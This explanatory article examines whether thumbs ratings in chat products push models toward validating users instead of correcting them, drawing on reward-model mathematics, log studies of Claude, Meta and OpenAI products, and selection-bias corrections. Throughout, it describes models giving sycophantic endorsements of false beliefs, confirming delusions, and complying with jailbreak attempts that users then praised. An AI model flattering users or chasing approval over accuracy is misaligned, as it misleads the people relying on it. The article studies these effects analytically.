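# Why thumbs-up ratings in chat products reward validation over correction

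## How a thumbs rating is collected and how it reaches training

Chat products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI let users give a reply an optional thumbs rating by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon. Companies use these ratings to find faults and compare versions of a model, and some have also used them to train the next version.

People may be more likely to click thumbs up when a reply tells them they are right than when it correctly tells them they are wrong. If so, a company that trains a model to earn thumbs up would be training it to agree with users.

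### One cold, two replies

Suppose someone with a cold tells a chat model that they will ask their doctor for antibiotics, expecting them to cure it by the weekend. The model might call this a smart plan and praise them for looking after their health. Or it might kindly explain that viruses cause colds, antibiotics act only on bacteria, and the cold will pass by itself with some rest.

The warm endorsement is validation, which means affirming the user's belief, plan, work or feeling, whether or not it deserves it. The kind disagreement is correction, which means accurately telling the user that a belief, plan or piece of work is mistaken or flawed. Sycophancy is validation that the facts or sound judgement do not support. The endorsement is sycophantic because antibiotics will not cure a cold. Much validation is not sycophantic. For example, a reply that comforts a grieving user affirms a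 feeling, and there is no error to correct.

Now change one detail. The user writes that a relative keeps urging antibiotics on them for their cold, and that they doubt the pills would help. The model agrees and gets a thumbs up. On the surface this looks just like the sycophantic exchange, since a user states a belief, the model endorses it and the user is pleased. But this user is right. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, sort replies by whether they match the user's claim and whether they match the true answer. Applied to the cold, their grid looks like this:

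| | Model agrees | Model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| User doubts that antibiotics will help (right) | Genuine agreement | Incorrect disagreement |
| User expects antibiotics to cure the cold (wrong) | Sycophantic agreement | Correction |

High ratings for agreement therefore don't show on their own that users prefer validation to correction, because they combine ratings from users who were right with ratings from users who were wrong. The relevant comparison is within the bottom row, between the ratings of two different replies to the same mistaken belief. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) similarly finds that, in tests of models, an aggregate agreement score doesn't show why a model agrees.

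Research definitions of sycophancy vary in strictness. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a popular one is a tendency to match the user's beliefs at the expense of truth. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) is stricter, requiring a cue from the user, a shift in the reply toward that cue, and a resulting loss of epistemic integrity. Vennemeyer and colleagues count only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody has stated an opinion, to separate ignorance from deference. That is a sensible rule for studying models, but it matters less for studying ratings, because the user with the cold reads and rates the same endorsement whether the model is ignorant or deferring.

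### From the click to the log

If the user gives the endorsement a thumbs up in an Anthropic product, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, along with any custom styles, preferences and model settings. It removes the link to the user's identity and may then train on the conversation. These terms appear in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers business products, and much the same terms apply to consumer accounts. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may also train on the entire conversation after a rating, even if the user has opted out of training in general.

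The rating log is the stored record of conversations and their ratings. It contains what the user and the model wrote and whether the user was pleased, but not whether the cold cleared up or what the doctor said. Anthropic also does not combine rated conversations with the same user's other chats, so if this user complains in a new chat a week later that the antibiotics did nothing, the original thumbs-up stays unchanged.

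### From the log to a reward model

Training needs a score for replies that no user has seen. Companies get one from a reward model, a second model trained on human judgements to predict how well a reply will be rated. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process at Meta, from user reaction to training. Meta used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of Meta AI can attach to a message, but a thumbs up can go through the same steps.

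They took a million examples from live traffic. Each contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the model's reply and a label: 1 if the reply had received a heart, 0 if it had not. They then trained a classifier to estimate the probability of a heart. Writing *x* for the conversation, *y* for the reply, *s* for the label and *p* for the estimate, the classifier's training minimises

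$$-\left[s\log p(x,y) + (1-s)\log\bigl(1-p(x,y)\bigr)\right].$$

The first term applies only to replies with a heart and shrinks as *p* approaches 1, while the second applies only to replies without one and shrinks as *p* approaches 0.

A missing rating counts as a zero here. The positivity rate, which is common in studies of rating logs, instead leaves out unrated conversations and measures thumbs up as a share of all thumbs ratings. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so Han and colleagues also oversampled the positive examples to make up a tenth of the data. This inflates the predicted odds of a heart roughly 110-fold for every reply, so the ranking of replies should stay the same.

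Such a classifier learns whatever in the text goes along with hearts. Han and colleagues read through the data and found hearts on encouraging messages, on friendly endings and on factual answers that users perceived as correct. To a user who believes antibiotics treat colds, an answer that agrees looks correct. The finished reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, which is unsurprising because nobody had given it labels for truth.

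### How an annotator's judgement differs

The older and still standard source of training judgements is the annotator, a person paid to compare or grade replies under written guidelines. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, an annotator sees two replies to the same prompt, marks which is better and by how much, and justifies the choice in a sentence or two. Three to five people judge each pair independently. The instructions encourage them to check claims online, and the project drops pairs on which they disagree widely.

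Unlike an annotator, the user with the cold sees only one reply, so they may never learn that a correction was available. They have no guidelines to follow and no duty to check anything. They also have a personal stake in the answer, because they are the one who is ill and a correction tells them that their plan to take antibiotics was wrong. An annotator reading the same exchange has no such stake.

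The difference carries over into the mathematics. Reward models built on comparisons usually minimise

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\bigr),$$

where *r* is the reward model's score, *y*<sub>c</sub> the chosen reply, *y*<sub>r</sub> the rejected one and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. Both replies answer the same *x*, so anything that lifts both scores equally, such as a cheerful topic, cancels out. A thumbs rating has no second reply to subtract. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, ran into this. The ratio of positive to negative labels differed so much between uses, for instance between romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could do well by recognising the use instead of judging the reply. Their models also gave too much weight to the user's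 mood in earlier turns.

Guidelines seem to change what annotators attend to, or at least what they write down. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, only 1.4% of the written justifications mentioned factors that the researchers classed as sycophantic. This is weak evidence about motives, since few annotators who had been told to focus on substance would write that they chose a response because it agreed with them.

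Guidelines don't always put truth first, either. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that annotators labelling training data for OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained on human comparisons, were told to rank helpfulness to the user above truthfulness. Truthfulness took priority only in the final evaluations. Han and colleagues make a fair case for listening to users, since annotators apply the researchers' idea of a good reply, which may not be what the people using the product want. That seems right on matters of taste, but the argument is much weaker on factual questions such as whether antibiotics cure colds.

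### From the reward model to the chat model

The next step is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines. The chat model writes replies to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In Meta's version, the model wrote four replies at a time and training favoured the best-scoring one. A penalty kept the model close to its base policy, meaning its distribution over replies before this training began. If endorsements score higher than corrections, the updates make the model endorse more and correct less, even if nobody instructs it to agree with users.

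The predicted rating is rarely the only score. Any score that training pushes the model to raise is a reward signal, and companies combine several, in the simplest case as a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y)=w_1r_1(x,y)+w_2r_2(x,y)+\dots$$

Han and colleagues gave helpfulness, as judged by annotators, a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, then trained three versions with the heart signal at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Some invented scores show why the weight matters. Suppose the helpfulness model puts the antibiotics correction 0.2 ahead of the endorsement, the heart model puts the endorsement 0.6 ahead, and safety is level. In a plain sum, helpfulness contributes 0.14 in favour of the correction. At a weight of 0.1 the hearts contribute 0.06 against it, and the correction wins. At 0.3 they contribute 0.18, and the endorsement wins. (The Meta team actually ran each signal on its own set of prompts, so there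 the weights governed how hard each one pulled on the shared model.)

Companies differ in how directly they train on ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that the company has used thumbs feedback to train its models. Nie and colleagues decided against using their thumbs-up predictor directly in reinforcement learning. Users tended to rate the final answer and skip clarifying questions, so the predictor scored long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The team instead used the predictor to help rank candidate replies, so that the best could serve as examples for the model to imitate. Annotators' preferences supplied the main reward.

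It is hard for outsiders to know how much weight ratings carry in training today's leading assistants. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude conversations, notes that developers now also train on synthetic data generated from written principles, but that some form of human feedback remains central.

### Choosing between versions

Ratings can shape a product without being used in training. Before a release, companies often run an A/B test, giving randomly chosen users different model versions and comparing how they behave. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings in these tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Meta's tests of its chat characters ran for a week, typically with a tenth of traffic on each version. Nie and colleagues judged the versions mainly by how many people engaged and how much.

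Removing thumbs ratings from the training reward would not stop them from favoring validation if the company still used them to choose which version to release. If one of two candidate versions, neither trained on ratings, endorses more bad plans and gets more thumbs up, shipping it for that reason selects for validation. A reward model can also help make this choice before release. Across ten model versions, the average heart score that Han and colleagues computed on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with changes in the live rate of hearts, and they proposed using it, together with other checks, to hold back weak releases. Ratings entered both the training and the release decision for OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. The update was trained with a thumbs signal, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported that it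 was released because of good A/B results, despite the doubts of staff who had tested its tone.

### Three claims

The charge that thumbs ratings reward validation over correction bundles together three claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

One claim is that users rate validation above accurate correction. An experiment can test this by showing comparable users different replies to the same mistaken belief.

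Another claim is that the preference for validation over correction is visible in the rating logs of live products. This is harder to establish because most users choose not to rate, and logs seldom record who was right. Users who received agreement may also have been having easier conversations.

The last claim is that training on the ratings makes models validate more. Evidence for this has to come from models, ideally two that differ only in whether the ratings were used in their training. Even if users dislike correction, the effect might not appear, because other reward signals could outweigh the ratings. Models could also become more validating when users don't mind correction, if the reward model learns to favor warm wording and the warmly worded replies in its data happen to be the ones that agree with the user.

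## What rating logs from deployed chatbots show

The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues comes closest to testing whether ratings in a live product favor validation. It covers 563,612 conversations that Claude.ai users rated between October 2024 and November 2025, about 43,000 from each full month. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs up. That share was higher in conversations where Claude risked distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

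This suggests that users often fail to mark down replies that could harm them. It is weaker evidence about validation and correction, because the researchers measured something broader than validation and didn't analyze replies that corrected someone separately.

### What the classifier flagged

Their subject was disempowerment. They count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about a situation are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A single transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so the researchers looked for the potential for each kind of distortion. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened out conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The top two grades look like this:

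| What the conversation might distort | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude validates questionable beliefs, leaves misperceptions unchallenged or gives biased information | Claude confirms delusions or fabricates information |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks Claude to decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgement over to Claude |
| Actions | The user regularly delegates significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions across different areas of life |

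Only conversations graded moderate or severe counted as flagged, and they made up less than a tenth of the log throughout. A reply that is merely sycophantic, or that lets a minor factual error pass, is graded mild, so the flagged group leaves out some everyday sycophancy. Endorsing antibiotics for a cold could be graded mild, or it could be graded moderate because it validates a questionable belief.

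On test conversations that people had also graded, more than 95% of Opus's grades were within one level of the human grade. But an error of one level can change a conversation's grade from mild to moderate, or the reverse.

### Higher ratings, and other possible reasons for them

Flagged conversations had a higher positivity rate than the log as a whole for all three kinds of distortion. The text of the paper does not give the size of these differences. Sharma and colleagues cautiously conclude that users at least sometimes view such conversations favorably in the short term, because ratings should have been lower if users had noticed the distortion and disliked it.

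The researchers found the same pattern in every domain, so subject matter alone doesn't explain it. People bring Claude both coding and relationship problems, and if failed code attracts many thumbs down, conversations about relationships will look good by comparison.

Timing is harder to rule out as an explanation for the higher ratings of flagged conversations. The monthly positivity rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. The flagged share also rose over that period, most sharply after May 2025. Flagged conversations therefore come disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall, so their positivity rate would exceed the yearly average even if users rated flagged and unflagged conversations alike within each month.

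Based on the monthly figures, if flagged conversations were twice as common from May 2025 onward as before, timing alone would raise their positivity rate roughly one percentage point above the average. Even if every flagged conversation came from the month with the highest positivity rate, the increase would be at most four points. A comparison within months would control for timing, but the paper describes only the comparison within domains.

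Opus also graded everything in the conversation up to the message the user rated, not just that message. Some of the worst conversations ran to dozens of exchanges, so a user might have clicked thumbs up on a helpful last message long after the exchange that caused the flag. As with any thumbs rating, the logs also don't show how the same user would have rated a reply that questioned their suspicions instead of confirming them.

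To find out what happens in flagged conversations, the researchers also analyzed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, sampled without regard to ratings. In conversations where beliefs were at risk, users usually sought validation, received it from Claude, and built on it. They rarely tested the belief against reality. High ratings in such conversations partly reflect users getting the validation they sought.

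### How much of the flagged group is validation

In the December sample, where beliefs were at risk, Claude's most common failure was sycophantic validation, followed by false precision about things nobody could know. Outright fabrication was rare. Where value judgements were at risk, Claude usually passed verdicts on someone's character, such as calling a partner toxic, or told users what to do. Where actions were at risk, it most often wrote a complete script, such as a message to a romantic interest that the user could send word for word.

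A user may give a thumbs up to a ready-made message because it saved them time, whether or not Claude agreed with them. The higher ratings for value judgements and actions are therefore poor evidence about whether users reward validation. The result for beliefs bears on this more directly, but its comparison group is unsuitable for comparing validation with correction. The grading scheme gives a grade of "none" both to conversations in which Claude corrects the user's misunderstandings and to ordinary accurate answers. The average for the whole log mixes those corrections with many recipes, translations and pieces of working code.

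Sharma and colleagues also looked for a preference in usage by correlating each domain's monthly share of the rating log with its monthly rate of flagged conversations. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and psychology and −0.92 for software development. These figures add little evidence of a preference because flagged conversations became more common over the year. A domain whose share was growing would therefore tend to show a positive correlation, and one whose share was shrinking a negative one, whatever users preferred. The researchers point out that such correlations could arise even if users disliked distortion everywhere but disliked it less in some domains.

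### Ratings once harm had shown

Using Opus to search the transcripts, the researchers found markers in some conversations that the potential harm had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written for them. The positivity rate was still above the baseline when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below it when they had made value judgements or taken actions that weren't truly their own.

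Sharma and colleagues attribute the split to awareness. Someone who now believes in a conspiracy against them doesn't know that anything has gone wrong, whereas the markers for the other two harms often include regret. Their explanation is plausible, but the split also partly reflects how the conversations were selected. The markers of a false belief taking hold included thanks to Claude and remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", while the markers of a distorted action included "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations selected for grateful remarks will have more thumbs up than those selected for regretful ones.

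The figure for value judgements may also rest on very few conversations, since the same search found no such case among the 1.5 million from December. What survives is a modest point about the instrument: a thumbs rating can register a harm only if the user has noticed it by the time they click. (Regret that arrives days later is a separate signal, which a later section takes up.)

### A test of a standard reward model

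If the logged ratings favor distorting replies, a reward model used in training might favor them too. Sharma and colleagues tested one, which they call a preference model, that was the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies.

Opus wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited a disempowering reply, such as a dubious claim for Claude to confirm. The researchers kept the 360 that most reliably drew such replies from a version of Haiku instructed to validate users and give them orders. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, then wrote 32 replies to each of the 360, and Opus judged which replies supported the distortion.

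The test used best-of-N sampling, which takes N replies to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. When N is 1, this gives the chat model's ordinary behavior, and raising N imitates stronger training on the reward. For comparison, the researchers ran two artificial selectors, one that chose a disempowering reply whenever it could and one that always avoided them.

As N grew, the standard reward model neither clearly raised nor clearly lowered the share of disempowering replies, so it didn't reproduce the bias toward them in the raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues add that Opus sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference. A flat overall result could also hide opposite changes, such as fewer endorsements of false beliefs and more bossy advice.

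One of the paper's examples shows how much this test differs from a test of validation. A user has drafted a message to a roommate about late utility payments and now wonders whether to let it go for another month. One reply disagrees with waiting and tells the user to send the message. The other also leans toward speaking up, but ends by asking what the user fears the roommate might say. Opus classed the first reply as disempowering, although it contradicted the user more firmly, and the reward model scored it higher, at 1.03 against 0.63.

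The test shows that a company's rating log can lean one way even when its reward model doesn't lean that way on these prompts. It doesn't show what a reward model trained on thumbs ratings would do.

### What users write back

Users also react in words, and public chat logs preserve those reactions even where they contain no thumbs ratings. Liu, Zhang and Choi studied two such logs in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, so it contains more odd and adversarial requests.

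The researchers labelled about 110 conversations by hand, marking each user message after the first as positive feedback, negative feedback or neither. Beyond the opening exchanges, more than half of user messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative and praise was rare, the reverse of the Claude log, where four ratings in five were positive. The products and models differ, but users also have a practical reason to type complaints, since the model may fix its answer, while typed praise gets them nothing. Users probably click ratings and type feedback at different moments, so findings about one don't necessarily apply to the other.

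Liu and colleagues scored users' requests with an automatic toxicity detector and found that, in both logs, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. When they read these requests, they saw users praising the model for not refusing improper ones. In the LMSYS data, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, and users praised it to encourage it to go further.

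This is a clear case of users approving of a reply they should not have received. But complying with a harmful request is a different fault from agreeing with a false belief, and it was not typical of praised replies in every dataset. In WildChat, which is closer to everyday use, the requests that led to praise scored slightly higher for quality than random ones.

These larger comparisons also rely on GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback, and it was poor at identifying praise. In the hand-labelled conversations, only about a quarter of the messages it marked as positive were positive, and it missed two-thirds of the positive messages. Errors this frequent would tend to shrink the measured difference between praised and random requests, so the true gap in toxicity could be larger than the small one found. They could also bias the result if the model was more likely to mistake some kinds of message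 for praise.

Liu and colleagues found that refusals were no more common before negative feedback than before positive feedback or in random turns, even though refusals, like corrections, withhold what the user wanted. Refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat. With 1,000 replies in each group, that is around 25 refusals per group in LMSYS and fewer than ten in WildChat, so only a large difference would have been detectable. Refusals were still too rare to account for most complaints in these logs, which more often followed unsuccessful attempts to help.

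### Whether the written feedback helps training

Liu and colleagues then trained models on this feedback. In the simplest approach, they trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to favor replies that had drawn praise and avoid those that had drawn complaints. With feedback from WildChat, Vicuna's score on WildBench, a benchmark of long and difficult requests from real users, fell from 26.0 to 24.3, while Mistral's rose from −19.0 to 11.7.

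A second approach used the content of users' complaints. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the replies they had complained about, either taking the complaint into account or working from the original request alone. For Vicuna trained on WildChat, using the complaints raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, from 6.4 to 6.9 out of 10, but lowered the score on WildBench from 28.0 to 23.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already well specified, and that a model trained to guess what users want but haven't said may follow explicit instructions less closely.

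These results show that a user's reaction is a noisy guide to what a better reply would have been, even when the user states the objection explicitly. They don't show a tendency toward sycophancy, because neither benchmark tests whether a model endorses false beliefs.

### The signs of satisfaction learned from thumbs

An earlier line of work at Microsoft turned thumbs ratings into written rules for recognizing a satisfied user. In a method called SPUR, GPT-4 read conversations that carried thumbs ratings and distilled the signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction in them. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, adapted the resulting lists slightly and applied them to nearly 149,000 WildChat conversations. They found signs of dissatisfaction in 13,582 and signs of satisfaction in 5,447. The lists are now mainly of historical interest, but they give a rough picture of what went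 along with a thumbs up or down:

| Signs of satisfaction | Signs of dissatisfaction |
|---|---|
| Thanks | Explicit annoyance or anger |
| Learning something | Asking for a revision |
| Following the model's suggestions ("compliance") | Pointing out a factual error |
| Praise | Unrealistic expectations |
| Sharing personal details | Not responding to the model's questions |
| Joking | Feeling that the model ignored the request |
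| Acknowledging or agreeing with an explanation | Perceiving lower quality than before |
| Ending on a positive note | Wanting more detail |
| Saying the answer is getting closer | Disliking the style |

None of the signs of satisfaction require the reply to be accurate. Only one sign of dissatisfaction, the one about factual errors, concerns accuracy, and it is based on the user's opinion. Suppose the person with a cold is told that antibiotics won't help, and replies that this is wrong because antibiotics cured their last cold. Under these rules, the model's accurate correction would count as a factual error.

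Under these lists, a conversation can count as satisfying even when the chatbot corrects the user. Someone who accepted the explanation about viruses, for example, would show signs of learning and acknowledgement. When Shi and colleagues had people review a sample, the most common reasons for dissatisfaction were requests for revision and factual errors. Users evidently care about accuracy when they believe they have spotted a mistake.

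Shi and colleagues also used the detected feedback to train models. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they reported gains on all three general benchmarks they tried. Those benchmarks don't measure agreement with false beliefs either.

### How seldom replies push back

Ratings of corrections are also scarce because chatbots rarely correct users. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined 131,484 personal conversations from April 2025. Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of those involving coaching, counselling, companionship or relationship advice.

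The true rate of correction must be lower than the rate of pushback, because pushback includes refusals. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), the classifier labeled whether Claude pushed back against or refused to comply with anything the user requested or said. In these conversations, Claude mostly resisted for safety reasons, for example when someone wanted dangerous weight-loss advice or a medical diagnosis.

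The classifier matched human labels 89.8% of the time on 100 conversations. If pushback was as rare in those conversations as in the main sample, a classifier that always output "no" would have done about as well, so the figure is best treated as approximate.

Rare pushback doesn't prove sycophancy, since many people seeking support have said nothing that needs correcting. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a newer study by Anthropic, looked at sycophancy directly. A classifier judged about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was also twice as likely to be sycophantic in conversations where the user had pushed back against it.

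Neither study compares ratings, but together they suggest that in some personal domains a rating log will contain many examples of unwarranted agreement and relatively few corrections. A reward model trained on such a log would have little data on how users respond to corrections, whether good or bad.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these log studies identifies replies that corrected the user and compares their ratings with those of replies that agreed. The data for such a comparison probably exist. Detecting a gap of five percentage points around a positivity rate of 80% would take roughly 1,100 rated conversations of each kind. If even 1% of the conversations in the Claude log contained a correction, the log would include more than 5,000 such conversations.

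For the reward-model test, Sharma and colleagues gave Opus instructions that include a category for replies that correct factual errors or challenge questionable claims with evidence. They applied the instructions to synthetic conversations, but someone with access could also use them on rated ones. For the 2026 study, Anthropic did use real conversations that users had shared through the thumbs buttons. It selected those in which older models had been sycophantic and had newer models continue them, as a stress test of whether the newer models would change course. It did not report how the users had rated the conversations.

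A useful comparison would include only users who expressed the same kind of mistaken belief, such as that antibiotics cure colds. Chat models can respond differently to the same message, so whether a reply endorsed or corrected the belief would depend largely on luck. Comparing first replies within the same month and model version would remove much of the confounding that affects the existing study. The comparison would still omit users who read the reply but didn't rate it.

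## Who rates, who stays silent, and how to reweight for it

Users leave most replies in a chat product unrated. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks in spring 2025. The developers sent it about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. At Meta, about 0.1% of messages received a heart. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, put the usual rate in commercial products at 0.5% to 5%, with replies on some topics rated 10 to 30 times as often as replies on others.

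A small sample can still give a useful estimate. If Google had picked those 200 replies at random and got a rating for each, it would know the share of satisfied users to within about seven percentage points. But users choose whether to rate, and their choice depends partly on what they think of the reply. A user's rating propensity is the probability that they rate a given reply.

Evidence from other products suggests that people are more likely to leave a rating when they feel strongly. Online reviews tend to form a J shape, with many five-star ratings, some one-star ratings and few in between. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012), Marlin, Zemel and colleagues asked 5,400 users of Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio how often they rated songs. For songs they loved, 94% said "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt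 neutral about.

Whether pleased or annoyed people are more likely to leave a rating seems to depend on the product. Columbia Business School's *Why Online Reviews Are Mainly Positive* describes an analysis of 280 million reviews on 25 platforms, in which people with favorable opinions were much more likely to post than anyone else. *Customer Motivation and Response Bias in Online Reviews* found that hotel guests were more motivated to post extreme and negative ratings. Nobody has published equivalent figures for chatbots.

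### A preference that isn't there

Suppose a chat model gives 1,000 validating replies and 1,000 correcting replies, and each kind pleases 60% of the users who get it. Suppose also that pleased users are more likely to rate when the reply validated them. A user told that antibiotics are a smart plan might be delighted and click thumbs-up, while a user who accepts that antibiotics won't help might close the app without rating. The log would then show more thumbs-up for validating replies, even though both kinds pleased the same number of users.

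| | Validating replies | Correcting replies |
|---|---|---|
| Pleased users | 600 | 600 |
| Share of them who rate | 3% | 1% |
| Thumbs up | 18 | 6 |
| Displeased users | 400 | 400 |
| Share of them who rate | 2% | 2% |
| Thumbs down | 8 | 8 |
| Positivity rate | 69% | 43% |

The log shows a gap of 26 percentage points, although users liked both kinds of reply equally.

To see where the gap comes from, let *q* be the share of users who are pleased, and let π<sub>+</sub> and π<sub>−</sub> be the rating propensities of pleased and displeased users. Then, on average,

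$$\frac{\text{thumbs up}}{\text{thumbs down}}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{\pi_+}{\pi_-}.$$

The true odds of being pleased are 1.5 for both validating and correcting replies. Selection multiplies those odds by 1.5 for validating replies, giving 18 to 8, and by 0.5 for correcting replies, giving 6 to 8.

A false preference for validation therefore doesn't arise just because annoyed users generally click more than delighted ones, or the reverse. That difference makes the positivity rates wrong for both validating and correcting replies, but it multiplies both sets of odds by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. The ratio becomes biased when pleased users' likelihood of rating, relative to that of displeased users, differs between the two kinds of reply.

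Selection can also hide a real preference for validation. Suppose validation pleases 70% of users and correction pleases 50%. Users rate 2% of the time, except that those who dislike a correction tend to leave without rating and do so only 0.8% of the time. For every 1,000 replies of each kind, validating replies then get 14 thumbs up and 6 down, and correcting replies get 10 up and 4 down. The positivity rates are 70% and 71%, so a company relying on these ratings would conclude that users like correction about as much as validation.

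By the same formula, a single positivity rate can correspond to very different shares of pleased users, depending on who rates. Around 80% of the ratings in the Claude log were positive, but they came from what Sharma and colleagues call a "self-selected subset" of users. If displeased users were 2.5 times as likely to rate as pleased ones, about 91% of all users would have been pleased. If pleased users were twice as likely to rate, the figure would be 67%.

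### Weighting each rating

The usual remedy is inverse propensity weighting, which weights each rating by the inverse of its chance of being recorded. Statisticians developed the method for surveys. A pollster who reaches one in ten young people and one in five older people counts each young respondent twice as much as each older one. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) brought the method to recommender systems, where people mostly watch and rate films they like.

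For *n* replies of one kind, let *s<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the user who got reply *i* is pleased and 0 if not, and let π<sub>*i*</sub> be that user's rating propensity. The estimated share of pleased users is

$$\hat q=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{rated}}\frac{s_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Reply *i* enters the sum with probability π<sub>*i*</sub>, and when it does, it counts for *s<sub>i</sub>*/π<sub>*i*</sub>. Its average contribution is therefore *s<sub>i</sub>*, the same as if everyone had rated.

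In the example, each thumbs up on a validating reply represents about 33 pleased users (1/0.03), so 18 thumbs up represent 600. Each thumbs up on a correcting reply represents 100 pleased users, so 6 thumbs up also represent 600. Both estimates come to 60%, so the false preference disappears. A company can use the same weights in training by multiplying each rated example's term in the reward model's loss by 1/π<sub>*i*</sub>.

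The calculation works only because the example gives the propensities. A real company can see from its log that users rated 2.6% of validating replies and 1.4% of correcting ones, but weighting by those rates doesn't change the share of thumbs up for either kind of reply. Thumbs up and thumbs down on the same kind of reply get the same weight, so the 18 thumbs up on validating replies would represent 692 users out of 1,000, which is still 69%. The weights have to differ between pleased and displeased users, and the company doesn't know which of its silent users were pleased.

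### Two counts and three unknowns

For each kind of reply, a log gives the number of thumbs up and thumbs down per reply shown. These two numbers depend on three unknowns, which are the share of users who are pleased, how often pleased users rate, and how often displeased users rate. As Morandi and Viswanathan point out, infinitely many combinations fit. A larger log of the same kind would not identify the right one. The 18 up and 8 down in the example could equally come from a product that pleases 90% of users, if pleased users rated 2% of the time and displeased users 8%.

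Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, used a simulation to measure how much ratings are skewed when displeased users rate more often. They took about 10,000 chatbot replies that GPT-4 had already scored and counted the 62% with high scores as pleasing. They then simulated users who rated some of the replies, with displeased users up to ten times as likely to rate as pleased ones, depending on the topic. Only 26% of the simulated ratings were positive, and weighting by each topic's observed rating rate raised the estimate to only 38%. The same weighting was almost exact when the chance of rating depended on the topic but not on the user's opinion.

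The researchers came closer by assuming that pleased users rate about 7% of the time and that displeased users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate. The estimate rose to 55%, with an uncertainty range of 38% to 72%. This improvement is less impressive because the simulated users behaved roughly as assumed. When the researchers made displeased users no more likely to rate than pleased ones, the same assumptions put the corrected estimate 12.5 points off, compared with 2.5 points for the raw positivity rate.

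Assumptions of this kind also wouldn't show whether users prefer validation. Applying the factor of 2.5 to the worked example would put satisfaction at 85% for validating replies and 65% for correcting ones. That 20-point preference doesn't exist. It would appear because the same factor is applied to both kinds of reply, even though users don't treat them alike. A company would need separate figures for people who have just been corrected.

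Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, address a related problem at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. They study positive signals, such as copying or liking a reply, that have no negative counterpart. A reply without a like might have displeased the user, or pleased a user who seldom likes anything. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one predictor for whether the user is pleased and another for whether the user is inclined to act. It uses both to estimate how likely each silent user is to have been pleased, trains them on those estimates, and repeats.

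On three public datasets with simulated likes, ImplicitRM predicted the true preferences better than every alternative on the main measure. On the hardest dataset, it explained 31% of the variation, compared with 12% for a model that counted silence as dislike and 6% for plain inverse propensity weighting, which in this setup also counted silence as dislike and did worse as a result. Models trained on ImplicitRM's scores also did better on safety tests.

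The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that its estimates for silent users are already correct. A log of likes shows only how often users are both pleased and inclined to click. If 1% of correcting replies get a like, users might be pleased by nearly all of them and seldom click, or be pleased by very few and click whenever they are. ImplicitRM has to use patterns in the text to distinguish these possibilities, which is hard for corrections because the same words may affect both satisfaction and the urge to click.

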